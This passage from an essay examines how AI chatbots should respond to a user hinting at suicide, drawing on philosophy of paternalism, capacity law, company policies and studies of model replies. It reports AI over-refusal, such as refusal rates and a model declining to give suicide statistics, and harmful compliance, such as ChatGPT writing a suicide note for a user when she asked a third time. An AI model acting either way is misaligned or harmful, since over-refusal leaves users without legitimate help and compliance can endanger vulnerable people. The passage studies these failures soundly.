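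Some writers defend hard paternalism. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope would allow it under seven conditions, and he answers the objections that it leads down a slippery slope, that people are the best judges of their own interests, and that they develop by choosing for themselves. The second objection is less convincing for a decision made in ten minutes of despair than for one that someone has considered for years. But a soft paternalist would also question the decision made in despair, so a company can justify most of what it might do for Dana without accepting hard paternalism.

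### Tests of capacity

Clinicians assess a patient's decision-making capacity to determine whether her choice should stand. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) notes that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, so anyone who doubts a patient's capacity has to show why.

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that clinicians still look for. The table applies them to a patient who refuses treatment for depression.

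| Ability | What the clinician checks | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She can explain in her own words what the doctor has told her. | She is too confused to follow. |
| Appreciation | She accepts that the facts apply to her. | She agrees that the treatment helps many people but is certain that nothing could help her. |
| Reasoning | She can compare the options in the light of what she cares about. | She can think only about her pain. |
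| Communicating a choice | She can state a decision and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it. | She agrees and refuses by turns. |

A patient can be deeply ambivalent and still have all four abilities. As long as Dana could name her reasons on both sides, being torn would count against her only if her answer kept changing.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar test in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Others must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, and may not treat her as incapable "merely because" her decision is unwise. However, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors detain a patient even if she has capacity. English law therefore allows some hard paternalism towards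 people with a mental disorder that it does not allow towards people with a physical illness.

Goldberg, in *How Bioethics and Case Law Diverge in Assessments of Mental Capacity*, argues that the four criteria for mental capacity are not sufficient at the bedside and proposes an additional standard of narrative coherence, meaning that a decision should make sense as part of the patient's life. This standard would help a clinician notice when a devoted dog owner suddenly gives her dog away. But it is dangerous in suicide cases, because a wish to die can seem coherent in someone who has been unhappy for twenty years.

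Philosophers also disagree about whether a riskier decision requires more capacity. *Should Capacity Assessment Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) explains that a faulty assessment can leave an incapable patient without protection or violate the autonomy of a capable one. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 for a sliding scale, on which the standard for capacity rises with the danger. Critics reply that a patient could then have the capacity to accept a safe treatment but not to refuse it, even though both decisions require her to understand the same facts, so she would be judged capable only if she agreed with her doctor.

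It is better to require the same abilities for every decision and ask for stronger evidence of them when a mistake would be worse. The same reasoning gives different actions different thresholds. A clinician would still examine a refusal of life-saving treatment more closely than a missed therapy session, but the patient could satisfy the clinician by answering more questions. If the required abilities rose with the stakes instead, someone who disapproved of the patient's choice could always raise the requirement again.

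### What ambivalence does to autonomy

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that ambivalence prevents a choice from being fully a person's own. Ventham and Coninx, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, quote his two conditions for ambivalence: the desires must be opposed by their nature, and both must really belong to the person. Someone who wants two flavours of ice cream but can afford only one scoop does not meet the first condition, because with more money she could have both. A person who wants to live and also to die often meets both conditions.

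Frankfurt thought such a person's will is divided, so no decision can fully express it. In his view, she can recover without losing or weakening either wish if she becomes completely clear about which side she is on, a state he called wholeheartedness. He did not think its absence was unusual. Frankfurt (2005) writes that the inner division that comes with examining ourselves exposes us to disorders that are "nearly impossible to avoid".

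If Frankfurt is right, an ambivalent person's decision to die is not fully hers, and someone who prevents it overrides less than it seems. But her decision to accept help would not be fully hers either. His view also seems to give a person the strongest claim to be left alone once she has put her doubts aside, and in Teismann and colleagues' model that is when the danger is greatest. Frankfurt could fairly answer that losing sight of a doubt is different from settling it, but an onlooker can't easily tell which has happened.

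Ventham and Coninx, whose chapter appeared in Baston and Weichold's *Exploring Suicidal Ambivalence* (2025), deny that ambivalence is a defect. Their example is Aoife, an academic who has to move to Italy to advance her career but also wants to stay near her partner, family and friends. She has good reasons for both wishes, and if she felt no conflict she would be overlooking something valuable. Wanting both also makes her notice and imagine more about each life, which better prepares her to choose. Ventham and Coninx draw on Justin Coates, who argues that she can act on one wish while still identifying with the other, and on Patricia Marino, who points out that conflict makes a person reflect when they might otherwise act on impulse. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, also reject wholeheartedness as an ideal and describe cases where ambivalence contributes to a person's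 wellbeing.

Ventham and Coninx conclude that ambivalence alone can't justify an intrusive measure, and that anyone who wants to intervene needs other grounds. That conclusion is sound. Aoife's case shows that being torn is not a symptom, but she has weeks to decide and a clear head, so her case doesn't show that a person in crisis is weighing her reasons well. Ventham and Coninx give an example of how this can go wrong. Someone who believes that she is a burden may ask what would be best for everyone, and her belief will lead her towards suicide. Dana's first message follows this pattern. She may be reasoning faultlessly from a false belief, so that belief is a better reason to doubt her choice than her ambivalence is.

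### Whether ambivalence justifies delay

One common argument for stopping a person who is ambivalent about suicide is that she also wants to live, so stopping her serves one of her own wishes. The argument is attractive because it seems to avoid imposing anyone else's values.

The fact that an ambivalent person also wishes to live isn't enough to justify overriding her stated wish to die, because somebody who helped her to die would be serving one of her wishes too. The same reasoning would justify a friend in hiding her passport on the morning of a flight she had mixed feelings about, or anyone in interfering with a divorce, a resignation or almost any other hard choice. Justifying intervention therefore requires a further reason to favour the wish to live.

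The risk of irreversible harm can justify overriding a person's stated wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide describes an approach called "err on the side of life". Onlookers usually cannot tell whether a suicidal person is choosing rationally. If they briefly stop someone who is, she can still act later, but if they let a confused person die, nobody can correct the mistake. This reasoning applies whether or not the person is ambivalent, but it doesn't extend to choices that can be reversed, such as going abroad.

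Overriding a person's stated wishes is justified only as a limited delay, and renewing that delay every day turns it into a prohibition. The time has to be used for something, such as finding out what the person wants after she has slept, and the force should be in proportion to how serious her intention seems. Even a short delay can do harm, since a person who spends a night on a locked ward may lose her job or her trust in whoever sent her there.

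Many suicidal people hope that somebody will intervene and give signs of it, so a person who is ambivalent may well agree to a phone call or a visit if someone suggests it. This is a reason to ask for her consent before overriding her stated wishes.

### Which self to heed

A user who is desperate at midnight and cheerful at nine has conflicting wishes. In *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, Cholbi rejects treating the cheerful one as the real person. In his view, others may interfere only to stop distorted reasoning from leading someone to defeat her own rationally chosen aims. They must be able to justify the interference to her as she is at the time, without appealing to who she used to be or to a wiser person she might become.

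Cholbi quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt to explain what depression distorts. Brandt writes that tomorrow's preferences count as much as today's in deciding what to do now, but a depressed person can be so fixed on her present suffering that she cannot imagine what she will want later. If Dana decides on Thursday night that nothing matters, without considering how she will feel when her sister arrives on Saturday, her reasoning fails by her own standards.

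The claim that the person will be grateful afterwards is a weak justification for intervening, though people who favour intervention sometimes make it. Many survivors of a suicide attempt are not glad to be alive, and nobody can know in advance who will be.

A person can settle some of this beforehand with a Ulysses contract. It is named after Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them not to untie him if he begged. Someone with a recurring illness writes down, while she is well, what she wants others to do when she is ill, even if she objects at the time. Anyone who later intervenes is then acting on her judgement instead of a stranger's.

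The contract is harder to apply when she does object. If she has lost capacity, it is excellent evidence of what she cares about. If she still has capacity, she may have changed her mind, and holding her to the contract would be hard paternalism on behalf of an earlier self. Someone has to decide which is the case during a crisis. She may also have signed under pressure from relatives or a hospital. A contract is therefore safer if it has a clear trigger, permits only a few specific actions and lets her cancel it while she is well.

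OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a limited agreement of this kind. An even more limited one would not involve another person. On a good day, Dana could ask the chatbot not to let her change the subject straight away if she ever writes that people would be better off without her. If she later wrote that and then said "Forget it, I'm fine," the chatbot would be following her own request by asking a second question.

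### Whether a wish to die can be rational

If a wish to die were always irrational, a soft paternalist would always have grounds to interfere. Two philosophers have argued for views close to that premise. Philip Devine held that nobody can rationally choose death because nobody knows what being dead is like. Christopher Cowley argued that choosing rationally involves looking towards a future, which suicide removes.

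Most philosophers now reject this reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Brandt replied that the choice is between a shorter life and a longer one, and a person can compare those without knowing what death is like. A dying patient makes a similar comparison when she declines a treatment that would give her a few more painful weeks. Margaret Battin has proposed conditions for a rational decision to die. The person must be able to reason, see the world realistically and have adequate information. Dying must also spare her future harm and fit her most fundamental interests and commitments.

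Such cases may exist, but they are probably rare among people who write to a chatbot in a crisis. Some people decide on impulse, some do not fully grasp that death is final, and others have unrealistic ideas about how their death will affect those they leave behind. Brandt observed that depression also makes people worse at judging probabilities. Cholbi reports that by most accounts 70% to 95% of suicidal people have a mental illness, but he warns that the figure is partly circular because suicidal thoughts are among the criteria for diagnosing some of those illnesses. He concludes that others should presume a suicidal act results from distorted reasoning unless they have evidence against it.

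A diagnosis or a strange reason for a decision does not prove that someone lacks capacity. In 1993 the High Court in London heard the case of C, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital, who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. His delusions included a great international career in medicine. The judge nevertheless found that he understood and believed what the doctors had told him about his leg and could weigh it, so they had to respect his refusal. Beliefs that sound like symptoms can also be true. A woman who says she is alone and that her family resents caring for her may be describing her life accurately, in which case she needs company and practical help whether or not she has capacity.

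Cholbi distinguishes between a mistake and a distortion. A person makes a mistake when she chooses badly despite having a sound mind and the information she needs, and others should not interfere. Her reasoning is distorted when illness or some other infirmity impairs it, and then others may intervene. He admits that they often can't tell the two apart, and in a case like Mill's bridge he recommends a modest response, such as a warning.

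Cholbi's theory also has a gap, which he acknowledges. Some people in despair no longer have any aims that an intervention could serve. His example is Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Immanuel Kant in 1793 that nothing attracted her any more. Because the theory justifies interference only for the sake of a person's own aims, it cannot justify stopping someone in her state, although hers is the kind of case in which people most want to help. Nor does it count the aims she might have later if the emptiness lifted. A person's present aims therefore can't be the only thing that matters, and the irreversibility of death has to count separately.

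### Szasz and the psychiatric survivors

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz regarded attempts by doctors or the state to prevent suicide as coercion that treats a legitimate exercise of freedom as an illness. On the view associated with him, people have a right to end their lives without interference, whatever their reasons. Libertarians often base this right on the idea that people own their bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ownership normally involves an owner, a separate thing that is owned and some way of acquiring it, and that each of these is hard to identify when the thing owned is a person's own body.

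Ownership may only be a metaphor for a set of rights, so this objection is not decisive. A more serious objection is that a right without exceptions would protect a feverish man who would be horrified by his behaviour the next morning as firmly as someone who had thought about her decision for years. Szasz usefully warns against treating every wish to die as a symptom, but he wrongly treats every such wish as a choice.

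Psychiatric survivors, former patients who campaign against forced treatment, make a criticism that is harder to answer. Many say that restraint and locked wards injured them and taught them to keep quiet about how they felt. Their criticism does not depend on a theory of ownership, and some evidence supports it. The essay *Suicide risk assessments* (2023) finds that strong paternalistic interventions are more common than people acknowledge.

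Cholbi reaches a similar conclusion in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA. He grants that paternalism can be justified in principle but argues that it must pass three tests. The person must be likely to attempt suicide, the measure must work better than one she would consent to, and it must make her life better overall. He thinks many interventions fail at least one of these tests. Predictions of suicide attempts are poor. A meta-analysis of more than 1,100 trials found that the most common treatments did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths, and Cholbi cites evidence that measures work better when people agree to them. Involuntary hospitalisation can also leave a person with trauma, stigma, fewer friends and worse job prospects, some of which may make her more suicidal.

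These tests are reasonable for force but too strict for milder actions. If the chatbot had to be confident that Dana would attempt suicide before asking her a second question, it would hardly ever ask. The comparison between voluntary and compulsory treatment is also hard to interpret, because people who accept help differ from people who refuse it and may have done better anyway. Someone who refuses every kind of help will get none without compulsion. Even so, Cholbi and the survivors give good reasons to try consent first. A company that wants to estimate the harm of an unwanted visit should ask people who have had one.

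### What is different for a chatbot

A chatbot cannot properly assess capacity. It can ask Dana to explain her reasons, but it cannot see whether she is drunk, feverish or fifteen years old, or whether somebody is standing behind her. It should still presume that an adult has capacity, as the law does, and doubt this only because of something she has written. If not knowing a user's state were enough to create doubt, a chatbot would have an excuse to interfere with everyone.

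A chatbot that declines to help isn't coercing anyone. Philosophers distinguish a right to non-interference from a claim to assistance, and a person can have the first without the second. When ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg, it did not restrict what she could do. A chatbot can therefore refuse to help with a suicide without first deciding whether the user's wish is voluntary. Refusals can still be insulting when the request is harmless. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper with written rules for a model, calls it disrespectful to withhold help on the assumption that a person can't handle it.

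Trying to change someone's mind also needs little justification. Pleading with a person or recommending counselling appeals to her reason and leaves the decision to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists deception, along with restraint and institutionalisation, among the measures that are harder to justify. A chatbot that kept Dana talking while the company secretly contacted somebody would be deceiving her.

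*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) criticises existing approaches to AI alignment for treating safety and autonomy as an either-or choice. Overriding a user's wishes damages her trust and encourages her to find a way round the system, while simply complying abandons any duty of care. The paper argues that these approaches leave the strategies in between largely unspecified. Those strategies include asking a question, explaining a refusal and offering a choice of people to talk to.

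A chatbot also lacks a clinician's duties and legal powers. A psychiatrist who wants to detain a patient has to examine her, and the patient can challenge the decision. A company can contact people with the power to detain Dana without anyone who knows her or has examined her taking part in the decision. The company therefore has reason to be more cautious than a clinician, but it is still responsible for what its product does. The lawsuits in California may clarify its legal duties to users.

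The motive for overriding someone's wishes also matters. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. Parry is not writing about AI, but a company might well use a user's good as a pretext, for example by sending the police mainly to avoid being sued.

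Leaving Dana alone with the chatbot is not necessarily neutral. *Fatal deception* describes autonomy as something people exercise within their relationships, and warns that chatbots can displace those relationships by offering company that demands nothing in return. A chatbot that encourages Dana to talk to her sister may therefore strengthen Dana's ability to decide for herself.

### Five conditions

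These arguments support five conditions for acting against what a user says she wants.

1. **Serious harm.** Her life is in danger, or she may suffer a grave injury. Smaller risks are hers to take.
2. **Real doubt about voluntariness.** Something she has written suggests that she is confused, overwhelmed or relying on a false belief. Ambivalence, a diagnosis or an unusual wish is not enough.
3. **Likely benefit.** The action can be expected to do more good than harm, including the harm it does if the suspicion is wrong.
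4. **Least intrusive means.** No gentler step would work in the time available, and she has had the chance to accept help voluntarily.
5. **Openness.** Users know in advance what the company may do, and the chatbot does not deceive her about what is happening.

The more an action goes against a person's wishes, the more clearly it must meet the conditions for overriding them. When Dana writes "Forget it, I'm fine", asking another question goes slightly against her wishes. But her life may be in danger, and her belief that everyone would be better off without her gives some reason to doubt her reply. Another question will probably do little harm if she is fine, and the chatbot could hardly do anything gentler. It is therefore justified in asking one more question, though not five, and it can be open by saying that it is asking because of what she wrote earlier.

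The chatbot should also help with the dog. Refusing would treat Dana as incapable because of a suspicion. The chatbot can mention that someone could look after the dog for a few weeks while she decides. A temporary arrangement would leave her free to change her mind, and she can turn the suggestion down.

Messaging Dana's sister now would not meet the conditions. Dana has not agreed to it, gentler steps remain, and the chatbot has no information on whether her sister would make things better or worse.

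Suppose Dana then writes that she intends to kill herself tonight. The danger is now clear, and her state may pass within hours, so there is good reason to doubt that her decision is settled. The chatbot should first urge her to contact a crisis line, emergency services or someone she trusts. If she refuses them all, bringing in another person against her wishes could be justified, provided that whoever comes is likely to help. The company would still need to have told users in advance that it might do this. If it has not, it must either break their trust or leave her alone, which is a strong reason to publish a policy before anyone is in Dana's position.

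The conditions lead to a different answer if Dana is terminally ill, has thought about her death for a year and is discussing assisted dying with her doctor in a country where it is legal. Little in her messages would then suggest that her choice is not voluntary, so the chatbot should not alert anyone. It could still ask how she is and decline to help her die.

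## Refusing, referring, asking or staying in the conversation

Dana has written that everyone would be better off without her, joked about it, and then asked for help finding her dog a new home. Asking her another question and helping her with the dog are both justified, but a company still has to decide how its chatbot should reply. A chatbot can respond to a request like hers in at least five ways, and the table gives an invented example of each.

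| Design | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Answer the request literally | "Of course! Rescue charities, your vet and local breed groups are good places to start, and a short profile with a photo helps a lot. Shall I draft one?" |
| Refuse | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Is there something else you'd like to talk about?" |
| Give only a helpline | "It sounds as though you're having a hard time. If you're in the US, you can call or text 988 at any hour to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline." |
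| Ask what is going on | "Before we look at options, what's happening that means your dog needs a new home? You said earlier that everyone would be better off without you, and I wondered if the two were connected." |
| Stay with her | "I can help you find someone for your dog, and a friend or a foster scheme might take it for a few weeks if you aren't sure yet. You also wrote that everyone would be better off without you, and people who feel like that sometimes think about suicide. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" |

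### Answering literally or refusing

If Dana is moving to a flat that forbids pets, the literal reply is the best of the five, because it helps her quickly and doesn't make her explain herself. With the invented numbers used earlier, more than nine in ten flagged users are, like her, not in crisis, so a company that looked only at user satisfaction would probably choose this design.

If she is making arrangements for after her death, the same reply helps her complete one of them, and she may lose an animal that gives her a reason to live. She may also take the reply as confirmation that others would be better off without her, because she wrote that, nobody reacted, and she then got brisk, friendly help with tidying up her affairs.

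Refusing gains almost nothing here, because information about rehoming a dog is harmless and Dana can find it with a search engine in a minute. A refusal would baffle her if she is fine, and if she isn't, she may conclude that the AI refused because of her earlier remark and keep such remarks to herself next time.

A chatbot should refuse some requests, such as one for details of a way to die. It can withhold dangerous information and keep talking to the person who asked for it, but many refusals end the conversation in the same sentence. Goel and colleagues conclude that refusal should depend on the specific help a person requests, and that the subject of suicide alone does not justify it. Filters that react to the subject can leave even basic factual questions unanswered. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study in which Gemini gave no direct answer when researchers asked how many Americans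 die by suicide each year.

### Giving only a helpline

A helpline connects a user to someone trained at any hour, and the software can give the number without an assessment of how serious the situation is. Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade. When a user writes that she is about to act, the number belongs at the top of the reply.

A referral comes too early for Dana, who has not said that she is suicidal, and it leaves out the help she still needs with the dog. Fear of involuntary hospitalization also keeps some people from calling. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that how a referral is made matters, as well as the referral itself.

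In a "warm handoff", a clinician introduces a patient directly to the next person who will help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. It is unclear whether a chatbot can do anything similar, but it could at least explain what happens on a call or help Dana work out her first sentence.

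### Asking before helping

Asking Dana what is going on is close to what clinicians do with an unclear remark, and her answer may immediately clarify the request about the dog. The weakness of this design is that the question comes before the help she asked for. If the help depends on her answer, she has a reason to say whatever will get it.

The wording in the table is also open, so she can explain in her own way, but she can also easily avoid the subject of suicide. She could answer fully and truthfully with "I'm moving" without saying whether she is thinking about killing herself. A chatbot that starts with an open question still has to ask the direct question afterwards.

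### Staying, and withholding only what could harm

The last design gives Dana practical help and asks about suicide in the same message. It relies on safe completion, which means answering only the parts of a request that can be answered safely. Dana's whole request about the dog is safe to answer, so she gets all the help she asked for.

That could change with Dana's next message. If she asks for a letter to go with the dog, the chatbot can write about the dog's meals, walks and fear of fireworks. If she also wants the letter to say goodbye to her family, the chatbot should leave that part out, tell her it has done so, and ask what she means by goodbye. It also has to give the same answer when she asks again, unlike ChatGPT, which wrote a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg at her third request.

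This design has risks too. Practical help could speed up the handover of the dog, although suggesting a temporary home makes it easier to reverse. A question about suicide straight after advice on foster schemes may startle someone who was only moving house. This reply is also the hardest of the five to write well, and the chatbot has to stay as careful throughout a long conversation, when its safeguards may weaken.

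It is still the best choice for Dana. She gets useful help if her request is routine, and somebody asks her about suicide if it is not. If the danger is clear, for example because she writes that she has already hurt herself, the reply should instead begin with emergency help and address her request about the dog afterwards.

### When she takes it back

Dana's last message is "Forget it, I'm fine." A chatbot that answers literally would accept this and drop the subject. One that refuses may keep refusing, because the earlier messages that triggered its filter are still in the conversation after she has taken them back. One that gives only a helpline can either repeat the number, which in effect contradicts her, or not mention it again.

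It is more awkward for a chatbot to ask questions before it helps, because this may give Dana a reason to say "I'm fine" whether or not she is. She still wants a home for her dog, and that answer may be the quickest way to get help finding one.

If the chatbot has already given her the help, she has no such reason to deny anything. It can ask whether such thoughts come and go, as a clinician would, and add that it will keep looking for places for the dog whatever she answers. If she doesn't want to discuss it, the chatbot should not raise it again unless she writes something new and worrying.

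### When the request is for a story

Suppose Dana had instead asked for a short story about a woman who finds a home for her dog before ending her life. A chatbot that took the request literally would write the story, including whatever detail she asked for about the death. A refusal or a bare helpline number would frustrate Dana if she were a novelist, and would leave her with nobody to talk to about it if she were writing about herself.

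It is worth asking Dana once whether the story is close to her own life or feelings, but her answer can't settle the matter, because a novelist and a frightened person may both say no. Safe completion is useful here because it does not depend on her answer. The chatbot can write the scenes with the dog and the woman's sister and leave out any practical detail about the death. If Dana lies, she still gets nothing dangerous. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT, by contrast, gave Adam practical details about suicide.

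A story can also do harm without any practical detail, by presenting death as peaceful or as a kindness to others. The chatbot should not write that version, but it can write one that shows how the sister feels afterwards or gives the woman a reason to hesitate.

### What OpenAI instructs its models to do

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document contains hard rules and defaults. Users cannot override the hard rules, most of which prohibit something, such as behaviour that could contribute to direct physical harm. A default applies until a user or developer asks for something different.

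The company defends this structure on grounds of autonomy. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding morality for everyone. It also accepts that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. Under this approach, the chatbot should normally do as Dana asks, since helping with a dog breaks no hard rule and she does not have to justify her request.

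The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two relevant rules from the February 2025 version, "Do not encourage self-harm" and "Support users in mental health discussions". The second was a user-level default, and OpenAI says in its 2026 post that an explicit instruction can override such defaults. An adult could therefore, in principle, tell ChatGPT to stop suggesting that she get help.

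The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Sophie Rottenberg's log for NPR, told the psychiatrist Allen Frances in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that suicidal people share prompts online for creating an AI therapist. These prompts can include an order never to refer the user to professionals or outside resources. Such an order is almost a Ulysses contract in reverse, because a person who may already be ill asks the software not to help her later. A chatbot could respect her wish by not repeating a phone number in every reply, but it should not treat the order as binding once she says she is about to act.

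OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to respond to self-harm by withholding instructions, acknowledging the person's feelings and directing them to help. This corresponds to safe completion with a referral added. For indirect signs like Dana's, the company relies on newer training that teaches its models to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation.

None of this guarantees what Dana will read. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it describes as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of their behaviour.

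### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI leans much further towards protection for users aged 13 to 17. According to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and should encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It should take extra care in several areas, including suicide and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. It should also avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults.

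If Dana were 15, the chatbot should still ask whether she is thinking of suicide. But it should urge her to talk to a trusted adult that evening, whereas it would only suggest this to an adult user.

It is difficult to know which users are 15. In December 2025 OpenAI was beginning to introduce a model that predicts users' ages. It said it would apply the teenage rules whenever it was unsure, and that adults could verify their age. Some adults will therefore get more protection than they want. This is a reasonable choice for conversations about suicide, because an adult treated as a teenager can correct the mistake, while a teenager treated as an adult has little reason to.

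Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic avoids two sets of rules by restricting Claude to adults. They also report that the company runs automated audits to reduce sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts. Claude can help with the dog and ask about Dana's earlier remark while the separate banner provides the number.

### How far practice differs

Saltz and Leibowicz compared what six companies had made public by February 2026. Most offered crisis resources, but they differed on whether the chatbot should continue the conversation.

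| Company | Published approach, as summarised by Saltz and Leibowicz |
|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | If a prompt very probably concerns suicide or self-harm, show crisis resources and do not continue the conversation. |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Respond with empathy, offer crisis lines and grounding exercises, and direct the user to professional care. |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Reduce agreement with hopeless thoughts, and show a crisis banner when a classifier detects risk. |
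| Meta (Llama) | Supply a safety classifier that developers can use to block replies, and leave the decision to them. |
| xAI (Grok) | Prohibit promoting or facilitating self-harm, and share crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently. |
| DeepSeek | No mention of suicide or self-harm in the terms of use. |

Grounding exercises direct a person's attention to her surroundings, for example by asking her to name five things she can see. A chatbot that offers one is acting much like a counsellor, a role it would avoid if it only referred her to a helpline.

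Saltz and Leibowicz warn that the comparison is not a ranking and that companies change their products quickly. The comparison does show that the response a person gets depends heavily on which app they open. Saltz and Leibowicz add that companies still disagree about what counts as a sign of risk, what a good reply is, when to involve another person and how to measure success. Each company works largely alone, because lawyers and competition discourage sharing.

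The approach they describe for Gemini could also leave mixed signals unaddressed. It stops the conversation when the risk looks very high, but a request about a dog would probably not seem that risky. Dana would get a literal answer unless the model connected the request with her earlier remark.

### Fewer invitations to talk as risk signals accumulate

A chatbot can gradually stop encouraging a conversation without ending it. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested this on OLMo-2-32b, a fully open-source model that performs about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks. They recruited 43 American mental health professionals, including three trainees. Of the 43, 38 had treated a suicidal client in the past year.

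The researchers began with seven risk factors, including hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression, past self-injury without suicidal intent, past suicidal thoughts and a past suicide attempt. They wrote statements expressing each factor and arranged them in random order for five fictional clients. The participants played these clients in sessions of about 90 minutes. They put each statement into their own words, sent it to the model, and coded the reply before sending the next one. A full conversation had seven exchanges, each revealing one more risk factor.

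Participants coded 829 replies for whether each one named the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out to someone, gave a specific resource such as a helpline, and invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

The model almost always showed empathy and told the client to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of its replies and invited the client to continue in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh exchange, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of what it was in the first exchange.

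Over the same exchanges, the odds that the model would name the danger rose by 62% for roughly every two further exchanges. So a client who had revealed a great deal was likely to get a sympathetic reply that recognised the risk and recommended help but did not ask to hear more. This is close to the design that only refers users to help, though the model had no rule to end the conversation.

How often the model recognised risk also depended on what the client disclosed. In a first exchange, it named the danger in an estimated 85% of replies to clients who disclosed past self-injury, but in only 27% of replies to those who disclosed past suicidal thoughts. It might name the danger even less often when someone mentions such thoughts indirectly, as Dana did, but the study did not test this.

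Judd and colleagues tested one model, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven factors. One person coded each reply, and that person had also written the message. Every exchange added a risk factor, so the number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation. OLMo-2-32b may issue fewer invitations in any long conversation, even one without risk factors. A comparison with neutral conversations would have shown whether risk or length was responsible.

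The clients' statements were also fixed in advance, so the model's replies couldn't change what the clients said next. This makes the conversations comparable, but a real user might have answered an invitation, or left if they didn't get one.

### What changes when models get instructions

The experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which instructions improved replies far more than risk labels did, also tested refusal. The models answered 1,504 posts from the Reddit forum, 1,500 from a set of social media posts about self-harm and 243 from X, each under four conditions: no extra information, labels, the protocol, and both labels and the protocol.

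GPT-5-nano classified each reply as a refusal or not. The broad definition of refusal included explicit refusals, generic sympathy that would fit almost any post, and replies that ignored what the person had described and just referred them to someone else. By this definition, giving Dana only a helpline number would be a refusal.

Without extra information, Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%, GPT-4o-mini refused 3.3% to 7.0%, and the other five models refused no more than 3%. The table shows the percentage of replies to the Reddit posts in which GPT-5-nano also found at least one of the 29 faults.

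| Model | No extra information | Labels only | Protocol only | Labels and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
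| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

With labels alone, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its share of faulty replies rose by 16 percentage points. With the protocol alone, refusals fell to 1.4% and faulty replies to 2.6%. In two of the models, suppressing an internal signal linked to refusal also reduced refusals but usually increased faulty replies.

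The protocol alone reduced faults significantly in every comparison except for gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash on the posts from X. When the models also got the labels, faults fell significantly in every comparison. The labels may have helped because a model with only the protocol had to assess how serious a post was. A company should therefore still give its chat model what its classifier detects, as long as the model also has instructions for using it.

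### What the protocol would do for Dana

The protocol has three levels. At the crisis level, the reply should be a short bridge to human help, under about 150 words, with no counselling or general advice. The model states its concern plainly, acknowledges the person's distress, gives emergency and helpline numbers and encourages her to contact someone who can be with her. It ends by asking whether she is safe and can reach one of these supports. At the middle level, the model responds to what she has described, asks directly about her safety, mentions the helpline and may offer one simple coping step. At the standard level, the model helps with the request and does not mention suicide unless the post calls for it.

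The protocol combines parts of several designs. The model refers people firmly when the danger is great, asks questions at the two higher levels, and gives ordinary help when it finds little sign of risk. At every level, it must not promise confidentiality or claim that it has contacted anyone.

But Dana could end up at the lowest level. A model that chooses the level itself needs to see hopelessness, or at least two of three other signs, before it moves up to the middle level. The signs are feeling like a burden or hating oneself, feeling alone or unloved, and having less fear of death or pain. Dana has clearly expressed only the feeling of being a burden. On a literal reading, the model should help with the dog and not mention suicide unless it decides that her words call for it. In a conversation like hers, one sign followed by a possible preparation for suicide should be enough to justify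 asking about it.

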